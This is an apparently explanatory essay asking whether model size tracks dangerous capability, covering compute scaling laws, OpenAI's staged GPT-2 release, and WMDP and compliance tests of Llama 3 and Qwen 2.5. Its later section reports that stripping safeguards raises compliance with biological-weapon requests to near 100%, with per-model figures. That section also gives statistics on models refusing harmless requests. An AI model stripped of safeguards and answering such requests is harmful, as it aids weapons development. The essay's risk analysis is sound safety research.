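# Whether parameter-count tiers track dangerous capability in language model families

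## Parameters, size tiers and hazard thresholds

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers usually release these models in families, which are groups of models of different sizes that share a name and a generation. Some developers let anyone download the smaller models but keep the largest on their own servers. They have commercial reasons for this, but the practice is also treated as a safety measure, on the assumption that the largest model is the most capable and therefore the most dangerous, while the smaller ones are harmless enough to give away. That reasoning works only if danger is concentrated in the largest models, which may be true for some kinds of danger and not others.

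Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so an "8B" model has eight billion of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large number of parameters arranged in a particular architecture. Training runs text through the network, compares each prediction with the token (a word or part of one) that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After billions or trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a good deal of the grammar, chemistry, computer code and other content in the text.

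Developers build models in several sizes mostly because of hardware. A computer must hold a model's parameters in memory to run it, and more parameters generally mean more arithmetic for every token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available machines into datacenters, consumer hardware such as desktop graphics cards, and edge devices such as phones and laptops. A family can include a model for each. For example, the American company Arcee sells its Trinity models in sizes of 6B, 26B and 400B (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). A model's size tier is its place in such a range. Anthropic does not disclose parameter counts for its Claude models, so the product names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, have to stand in for the tiers.

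### Hazard thresholds and weights that nobody can recall

A hazard threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or withholds release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give examples of capabilities that might lie beyond such a line:

- enabling a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons
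- producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with little instruction
- offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

Anderljung and colleagues concede that it is unclear where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. To judge whether a model meets that description, testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what the model could contribute to severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues want the results to determine how the model is released, from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with safeguards, to no deployment.

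Mistakes are much more serious with an open-weight model, one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, add filters, retrain the model or switch it off. The developer can do none of this to copies that other people hold. Anderljung and colleagues ask developers to repeat their risk assessments after release, because new techniques can make an old model more capable, and then to update the safeguards. With open weights, the developer can repeat the assessment but can't update the safeguards on copies already downloaded. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer who publishes a small model therefore has to judge correctly both what it can do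 now and what other people will make of it later. Wrongly holding back a harmless model is easier to correct, because the developer can still publish it later.

Meta's recent releases show a developer opening a smaller model while keeping a larger one closed, and how quickly that boundary can move. In August 2026 the company published Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), suits local use for privacy and lower cost. The larger Muse Spark was still proprietary then (Fortune, 2026). In October Meta also published the weights of a Spark model, Muse Spark Open, which it ranked below its newer Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of an internal risk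 framework; the company did not justify the release by size. A size tier and a test result can support the same decision, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell which one determined it.

### Training compute

Parameter count leaves out how much training a model received. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, captures that as well, and the EU's AI Act uses it as a trigger for extra duties. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the usual approximation:

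$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That makes about six operations per parameter, so each token requires about 6*N* operations.

Two examples show how far compute can vary while *N* stays put. Meta trained its first 7B LLaMA model on 1.0 trillion tokens and the 7B model of the next generation on 2.0 trillion, by the figures in van Duijn and colleagues. The formula gives

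$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.0 \times 10^{12}) = 4.2 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for the older model and 8.4 × 10²² for the newer one. Both models carry the label "7B", and one of them had twice the training.

A more extreme example is the 8B model of LLaMA-3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model of this size. Training an 8B model on that many tokens would take 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The two models would have the same parameter count, but their training compute would differ by a factor of about 94.

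### Chinchilla and Gopher

In 2020 the accepted advice was to use additional compute mainly to train larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Laboratories followed this advice with models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

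Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. They found that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their results differed from those of Kaplan's team partly because that team had kept the learning-rate schedule (the plan for gradually shrinking adjustments to the model during training) fixed, which distorted comparisons between short and long runs. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters.

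Hoffmann and colleagues then trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70B parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two large runs, and they warn that a model trained on four times as much text has had more chances to see test material. For that reason, they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where Chinchilla's margins are wide.

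Their fitted formula helps to explain the result:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. For Gopher, the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.25. For Chinchilla, they are 0.08 and 0.16. Gopher was already so large that more parameters could hardly have helped it, but it had far too little training data.

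The same arithmetic applied to LLaMA-3 8B gives a total of about 1.95, slightly below Gopher's 1.99, from a model with one thirty-fifth of the parameters. This estimate is rough, because the formula is based on runs with at most about 500 billion tokens and on different training text, so 15 trillion tokens is a long extrapolation. But the direction reflects a deliberate practice. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that developers train small models far beyond the 20-to-1 ratio because the extra training is a one-off cost, while a small model is cheaper every time someone uses it. This commercial incentive makes small models more capable, and these are also the models developers are most inclined to publish.

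Larger models can still be better within a family. If a developer trains every size on the same tokens, *D* is constant and the formula gives a lower loss for a larger *N*. But a judgment such as "8B is harmless" becomes unreliable when someone carries it from one generation to the next.

### Total and active parameters

For many current models, even the parameter count is ambiguous. A dense model such as Chinchilla uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives two figures for the model, 816B total parameters and 42B active ones, which means the model uses about 5% of its parameters for any one token.

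Muse Spark Open has nearly twelve times as many total parameters as Chinchilla, but fewer active ones. Which count matters depends on the purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the active parameters, while the capacity to store knowledge depends on the total, and that the machine must hold all of them in memory. The *N* in the compute formula should therefore be the active count; using the total for Muse Spark Open would overstate its training compute about 19-fold. It is less clear which count to use for hazards. My guess is that dangers that depend on recalling obscure facts track the total more closely than dangers that depend on long reasoning do.

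Developers can also change one count without changing the other. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's sovereign AI project, describes raising the number of experts from 192 to 256, which increased total capacity while active parameters stayed at 33B. The size range within a family also depends on which count is used. Arcee's largest Trinity model has about 67 times the total parameters of the smallest, but only 13 times the active parameters (13B against 1B). A smaller ambiguity in older work is whether the count includes embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team left them out and Hoffmann's team included them.

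A rule that allowed the release of any model under 50 billion parameters would have to specify which parameters to count. It would also be easy to get around. Heim and Koessler note that pruning, which removes parameters after training, can lower the count without necessarily lowering capability.

### What else changes capability at a given size

Four more terms recur in the cases.

- **Post-training** is the training after the main run (pretraining) that shapes how a model behaves and what it does well.
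- **Distillation** trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as Meta did when it made Glimmer from Muse Spark.
- **Test-time compute** is the computation a model spends while answering, for instance on longer reasoning or on repeated attempts at the same problem.
- **Elicitation** is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

Post-training and distillation can make a small model more capable without adding parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that fine-tuning, a form of post-training on a narrower set of examples, often lets a small model outperform a larger general one on a specific task. Users also partly control test-time compute, and can let a small model try a task a hundred times where evaluators let it try once. Scores also depend on elicitation, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little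 to find it. Heim and Koessler stress how difficult it is to prove that a capability is absent.

### Three claims about size and danger

The case for releasing by size mixes together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The *ordering claim* is that within one family and generation, larger models are more dangerous than smaller ones. The scaling results make this a reasonable default, but it need not hold. Van Duijn and colleagues describe inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In one test, the model had to judge whether a bet was worth taking after seeing examples in which good bets always won and bad ones always lost. As training compute increased, accuracy fell below chance. Post-training can also change the order if a developer gives one size more of it than another.

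The *cut-off claim* is that only the largest size in a family is above the hazard threshold. A developer needs this to be true to justify publishing the other sizes. The claim would be more plausible if abilities appeared suddenly at some scale, leaving a natural gap between the top tier and the rest. Researchers reported such jumps in 2022. Others replied a year later that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly with scale. If they are right, the threshold can fall anywhere among the sizes, which the developer chose to suit graphics cards and phones.

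The *stability claim* is that the size at which models cross a threshold stays about the same over time. If it is false, a size that was safe last year may not be safe this year. Researchers track changes in capability per parameter using capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the given model's own parameter count.

A hypothetical example shows how one claim can be true while another is false. Suppose a developer tests three generations of a model family on a hazardous task, scores them from 0 to 100, and sets the threshold at 50.

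| Size | Generation A | Generation B | Generation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 12 | 28 | 52 |
| 70B | 31 | 54 | 66 |
| 400B | 58 | 71 | 80 |

The ordering claim holds in every column. The cut-off claim holds in generation A, where only the 400B model scores above 50, but fails in B and C. The stability claim fails from each generation to the next, since the smallest size above the threshold drops from 400B in A to 70B in B and 8B in C. A developer who tested generation A carefully might have concluded that 70B was a safe size and published the 70B model of generation B on that basis. That model would have been above the threshold, even though larger models were more dangerous than smaller ones in every generation.

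The ordering claim is useful when thorough testing finds that a generation's 400B model is below the threshold, because the smaller models should then be below it as well. If the 400B model is above the threshold, the 70B and 8B models could be above or below it, so the developer has to test them.

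## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model family from smallest to largest

GPT-2 was the first prominent language model whose developer used size to decide what was safe to publish. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, in four sizes: 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B parameters. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Even the largest version was less than a fifth the size of an 8B model, but it could generate text that stayed coherent for a page or more, and OpenAI considered the quality of its samples unprecedented.

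### Four releases in nine months

With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released only the 124M model and withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to revisit the strategy in six months and gave no schedule for releasing the larger sizes. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI did not adopt the idea of a "staged release" until May.

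That month OpenAI published the 355M model. It judged the risk of misuse higher than for the smallest model but substantially lower than for the 1.5B model, and believed that many others could already train something comparable. This ranking was based largely on judgment, since the surveys of how readers responded to each size began only that summer. OpenAI also gave outside partners access to the two largest models for research.

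The 774M model followed on August 20, although some of the findings OpenAI published with it were reasons to wait. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and automatic detectors were not accurate enough to rely on. One reason to release the model was that OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the process, adds that the company had seen minimal misuse and many useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction.

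OpenAI released the 1.5B model on November 5, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported. OpenAI explained that people found the model's output only marginally more credible than the 774M model's, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Others had published larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

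### How much credibility each step in size bought

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch ran a series of surveys that were the closest thing in this process to a dangerous-capability evaluation. In the first round, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable versions by hand. About 66% of readers found the 355M model's stories credible. The figure for both larger models was around 75%, which was statistically similar to the figure for the real article. One story from the 774M model scored higher than the real article.

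Hand-picking hides differences between models, because even a weak model sometimes produces a good story. In October 2019, Kreps and McCain therefore removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article, and a short program removed advertisements and other stray text. The appendix to the resulting journal article, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), lists 203 respondents for the 355M model, 199 for the 774M and 207 for the 1.5B. The respondents, who were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. The researchers converted the sum of the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

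| Size | Released in 2019 | Multiple of previous size | Mean credibility | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | February 14 | – | not surveyed | – |
| 355M | May | 2.9 | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | August 20 | 2.2 | 6.72 | 0.58 |
| 1.5B | November 5 | 2.0 | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The last column divides the gain in credibility by the number of doublings in size (the exact size of the largest model was 1,558M):

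$$\frac{6.72-6.07}{\log_2(774/355)} \approx 0.58 \qquad \frac{6.91-6.72}{\log_2(1558/774)} \approx 0.19$$

Doubling the model's size from 774M to 1.5B parameters raised its credibility score about a third as much as the earlier doubling from 355M to 774M. The gain per 100 million added parameters fell from 0.16 points to 0.02. The 355M model scored significantly below both of the others, but the difference between the 774M and 1.5B models was not statistically significant. Spread over the three questions, that difference is about 0.06 of a step on each four-point scale.

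Solaiman and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because readers often explained mistakes away and cared less about accuracy, which varied more between model sizes than believability and clarity did. If so, larger models were improving in a way that barely raised their survey scores. The researchers also suggest that the 1.5B model's advantage lay mostly in its best stories. The evidence for this is thin: 19 readers gave it full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model.

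The survey has other limits. All the stories continued one article, the October round had no real article for comparison, and the researchers tested the model sizes one after another instead of randomly assigning readers to them. The researchers were also not fully independent of OpenAI. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclose in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that Miles Brundage worked for OpenAI and that the company provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement. The drop from 0.58 to 0.19 is still plausible, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

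### Detection and extremist fine-tuning

OpenAI also tested whether software could tell GPT-2's text from human writing, and found that the larger model's text was harder to detect. When half the samples were synthetic, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, a simple word-frequency classifier was right 88% of the time for the 124M model and 74% for the 1.5B model.

But the result also depended on how the user drew words from the model. The figures above are for sampling from the model's full range of predictions. When OpenAI restricted each choice to the 40 likeliest words, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. The largest model on the restricted setting was therefore easier to detect than the smallest on the open one. For the 1.5B model, changing this one setting moved accuracy by 19 points, more than the 14 points between the smallest and largest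 models on the open setting. (Human readers may react the other way. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which people found text from the restricted setting harder to spot.)

A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, caught the 1.5B model's text about 95% of the time. If one article in a hundred were synthetic and the detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, about five of every six flags would be false. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

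Another partner, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, studied deliberate misuse. Its researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-2 on each of four collections of extremist writing (right-wing, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist). They had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and continue from its own last sentence three times, which produced about 50 texts per version. The texts' vocabulary and topics differed clearly by ideology, though the right-wing texts occasionally included attacks on Christianity. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder to recognize with GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But GROVER almost never misclassified human writing as machine text, so the researchers thought even a few flags on one account would be grounds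 for suspicion.

Anyone who had downloaded a GPT-2 model of any size could fine-tune it. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by David Adelani and others, who fine-tuned the 124M model, which OpenAI had considered safe from the start, to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Withholding the larger models didn't remove the capability for that kind of abuse.

### Misuse and replication while the largest model was private

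OpenAI looked for real misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, but that these discussions had declined by mid-May. They found a few explicit plans but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers concede that this kind of monitoring can't reveal much about skilled criminals or states, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

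The record was also short, since the 774M model had been public for only eleven weeks when OpenAI released the 1.5B. A lack of visible misuse of smaller models is weak evidence about a larger one unless the two are close in capability, and OpenAI's evidence that they were close was the October survey.

Meanwhile, others were trying to build the withheld model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described one attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* in June 2019. It took about 200 hours of work, 600 to 800 euros, and a large amount of free computing power from Google. Leahy planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but decided not to after talking with other researchers. Leahy reported in *Addendum* that the copy matched OpenAI's model in most technical details but performed significantly worse, despite having the same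 parameter count.

In late August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5B copy of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most test sets. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stresses that neither student had worked on language models before. The paper argues that a great many other people could therefore do the same, so withholding the model protected nobody. It also argues that large language models were the best tool for detecting generated text. OpenAI's experiments cast doubt on that claim, because detectors based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, consistently beat detectors of similar capacity based on GPT-2.

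The students had to rebuild the withheld dataset as well. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading their version almost 500,000 times a month. Companies were catching up too. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and in September Salesforce made its large model CTRL freely available. Max Woolf soon tested whether CTRL could write the fake news OpenAI had worried about, and published scripts for running it cheaply (minimaxir, 2019).

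### Critics and defenders

Academics were mostly hostile at first. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility, when other groups were already working on similar models. Mark Riedl granted that the work was good, but objected that secrecy made it seem more important than it was and prevented others from checking it.

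The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special is the weakest of these complaints. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by what GPT-2 could do. The complaint about reproducibility is stronger. Outsiders did replicate the model, but they either got computing power for free or had to pay for a lot of it, so the restriction most affected researchers with little money.

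The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, that the public had never relied so much on social media for the truth, and that researchers had to start weighing how their publications could be misused. Kreps and McCain also defended it in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, because it gave time to monitor how people used the model and to put safeguards in place. The delay did produce the surveys, the detector and the extremism study. OpenAI could have commissioned all of these before publishing anything, but it could learn what strangers would do with the model only from the smaller releases.

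*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, accepted staged release but called for a neutral third party to choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to report unflattering results. OpenAI's agreement with its partners gives this concern some support because they needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

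Jack Clark, who helped make the original GPT-2 release decision at OpenAI, looked back on it in a 2024 essay. According to the summary in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark learned that people can be right about a future danger and still have little chance of predicting when it will arrive, which makes imagined risks a poor basis for present policy.

### Whether there was a line between 774M and 1.5B

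GPT-2 supports the ordering claim, with qualifications. Larger models produced text that was more credible on average and harder to detect. But hand-picking outputs was enough to make the 774M model's text as credible as the 1.5B model's, and a sampling setting could matter more than a twelvefold difference in size. The ordering held when people used all the models in the same way, but misusers have no reason to do that.

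The evidence gave less support to the cut-off claim. The gap in credibility scores between 355M and 774M was the only one that might have justified a cut-off, but OpenAI placed its last cut-off above 774M and then found no significant difference between the models on either side. The company also never named a credibility score or detection rate at which it would have withheld a model permanently, so there was no hazard threshold for any model size to cross.

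OpenAI treated the small gap between the 774M and 1.5B models as a reason to release the larger one. The gap could equally have meant that the 774M model, which could no longer be recalled, was about as dangerous as the 1.5B model. Comparing each model with the one already released is reasonable for a single decision, since the developer can still control only the added risk. But by repeating the same reasoning, a developer could justify releasing a model of any size, as long as each step was small.

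## Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5: hazardous knowledge from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters

The GPT-2 surveys measured how readers reacted to a model's text, not whether larger models also hold more of the knowledge needed to build a weapon. Open-weight families make the second question easier to study, because their developers disclose the sizes and anyone can give every size the same test. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested Meta's Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. All these models are dense, so each has only one parameter count to compare.

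### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

A model is useful to an attacker only if it has the relevant knowledge and answers the attacker's questions. Ideally, one test would cover both, using realistic dangerous questions and answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk, so they measured knowledge and compliance separately and multiplied the results.

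The FAR.AI researchers tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Dombrowski helped create. It has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. One chemistry question asks whether mustard gas is a solid, a liquid or a gas at room temperature. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge because a dataset of truly sensitive information would help attackers. The FAR.AI researchers counted the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal could not lower the score.

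The compliance test used 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons, written with the help of a language model. An automated judge decided whether each response complied or refused. The dataset contains no correct answers, so a compliant response counts in full even if it is wrong.

Multiplying the two figures gives what the researchers call effective dangerous capability. They calculated it for each model as released and again after they had removed the model's safeguards. For Llama 3.1 405B, the results are

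$$0.85 \times 0.03 \approx 0.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

The difference of 0.65 is the *safety gap*, the part of the danger that only the safeguards were preventing. The calculation assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is too high if models do worse on dangerous requests.

The table gives the biology results for all eleven models. The researchers removed safeguards in more than one way, and the last two columns show the results of a method they applied to every size.

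| Model | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Compliance as released | Product | Compliance without safeguards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 58% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 39% | 0.32 | 81% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 78% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 80% | 0.68 |
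| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 0.38 | 51% | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 79% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 0.32 | 98% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 0.18 | 92% | 0.77 |

### A slope with no step near the top

Accuracy rose with every increase in size in both families. Removing the safeguards barely changed it, except in the smallest Qwen model, where it fell from 51% to 45%. About a quarter of random guesses are right, so the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score of 57% is what it would get by answering 43% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessing on the rest. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 times as many parameters, answered about 80% correctly without guessing, which is not quite double.

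Each doubling of size also added less as the Llama models grew, from almost 6 points between 1B and 3B to 5 points between 3B and 8B, about 3 between 8B and 70B, and only about 1 between 70B and 405B. The largest single jump in the table, 16 points, is between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models, both small enough to run on a phone.

Nothing in these numbers marks off the largest model from the rest. A threshold of 84% would put only the 405B Llama above the line. With a threshold of 80%, the 70B models would be above it too, with 70% the 8B model, and with 60% the 3B model. Someone has to choose among these, and the data give no reason to prefer one. (Meta published the weights of every size, so in this case the choice had no practical effect.)

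The biology scores of the 70B and 405B models are also only two or three points apart, which is close to the limit of what the test can detect. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. Scores may flatten partly because the test runs out of difficult questions. In chemistry, where scores are lower, the gap is wider. The two 70B models score 65% and 67%, and the 405B model scores 73%. A cut-off just below the largest size would be easier to defend for chemistry, though six to eight points is still a modest gain for a model nearly six times larger.

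One way to avoid an arbitrary threshold is to compare models with people. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a baseline from two specialists who worked without reference materials and scored 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. In both subjects, a threshold at these scores would fall between the two smallest models in each family (1B and 3B for Llama, 0.5B and 1.5B for Qwen). Two people are a weak basis for a threshold, but applying this one would mean withholding every model except the smallest in each family, including some that run on a laptop.

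### Compliance does not follow size

Compliance follows a different pattern. As released, most of the Llama models complied with at most 3% of the biology requests, but Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% and Llama 3.3 70B with 18%. The product for Llama 3.1 70B is therefore more than ten times that of the 405B model. Shanghai AI Lab found the same oddity using different questions. Llama 3.1 70B refused 63% of the lab's openly harmful biology requests, while the 8B and 405B models refused all of them.

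In the Qwen family, the order is nearly reversed. The two smallest models complied with about three quarters of the requests, and the two largest with about a fifth. With safeguards intact, the most dangerous Qwen 2.5 model by this measure is the 1.5B, which scores almost three times as high as the 72B. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes a similar tendency in a test of 52 models. Many of the models that rarely refused dangerous requests in that test were older or smaller.

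Small models can still refuse often, however. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection AI ran SecureBio's test on 13 open-weight models. Meta's 30B Muse Glimmer refused most often, at 77%, followed by Reflection's own Beam model, with 501B total parameters, at 65%. Reflection also made a rare controlled comparison during development by increasing a model used in safety training from 100B to 501B while keeping the data and recipe fixed. Refusals of harmless requests fell by almost half, while performance on harmful requests got about 3% worse. Refusal rates seem to depend mostly on post-training, and a larger size mainly helps a model tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

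For an open-weight release, the columns for models without safeguards matter more, because the developer can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards. In those columns, the products again rise with model size, from 0.33 to 0.68 in the Llama family and from 0.23 to just under 0.8 in the Qwen family. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with scale, and that developers who test only the safeguarded version will underestimate the risk. At the time, they found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models without safeguards.

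Greater knowledge explains only part of the widening. Between the 1B and 405B Llama models, accuracy grew by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance without safeguards by about 1.4, so nearly half of the increase came from the small models still refusing more often. A better method of removing safeguards could change that. Another method the researchers tried brought compliance to 98% in the 8B model and 99% in Llama 3.3 70B, so the products of accuracy and compliance were 0.73 and 0.81. They could not produce a good 405B version with it. When models answer nearly every request, the sizes differ almost entirely in accuracy, which varies by about 12 points from 8B upward.

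### Other tests, other orders

Shanghai AI Lab gave a wider range of biology and chemistry tests to 18 models in mid-2025. Its WMDP-Bio scores are within three points of FAR.AI's for all seven models that both groups tested, so the slope does not depend on one laboratory's method. All 18 models, from 7B up, beat the expert baselines in both subjects. The highest biology score, 87.7%, came from o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

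The order breaks down on some of the tests that are closer to laboratory work. These are the results for the three sizes of Llama 3.1, in percent:

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 71.6 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 60.5 |
| WMDP-Chem | 53.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 43.3 |
| BioLP-Bench (finding a planted error in a protocol) | 2.3 | 3.6 | 12.0 | 38.4 |
| ProtocolQA (fixing a failed protocol) | 46.3 | 40.7 | 45.4 | 79.0 |
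| LitQA2 (facts from research papers) | 35.2 | 33.2 | 18.6 | 70.0 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33.3 | 27.3 | 12.1 | 60.0 |

The 8B model beat the 405B on the last three, and on two other tests of looking up information. Some of these exceptions are probably weak evidence about danger. LitQA2 is designed for models that can search the literature, but Shanghai AI Lab provided no tools, so the models had to answer from memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model overall, scored 18.1% on it, about the same as Llama 405B. This is probably because stronger models decline to guess more often, since at least some questions in this collection offer "insufficient information" as an option. Cloning Scenarios has only 33 questions, so each is worth three points. On ProtocolQA, the 8B and 405B models differ by less than one point, but even a tie is surprising when one model is fifty times larger.

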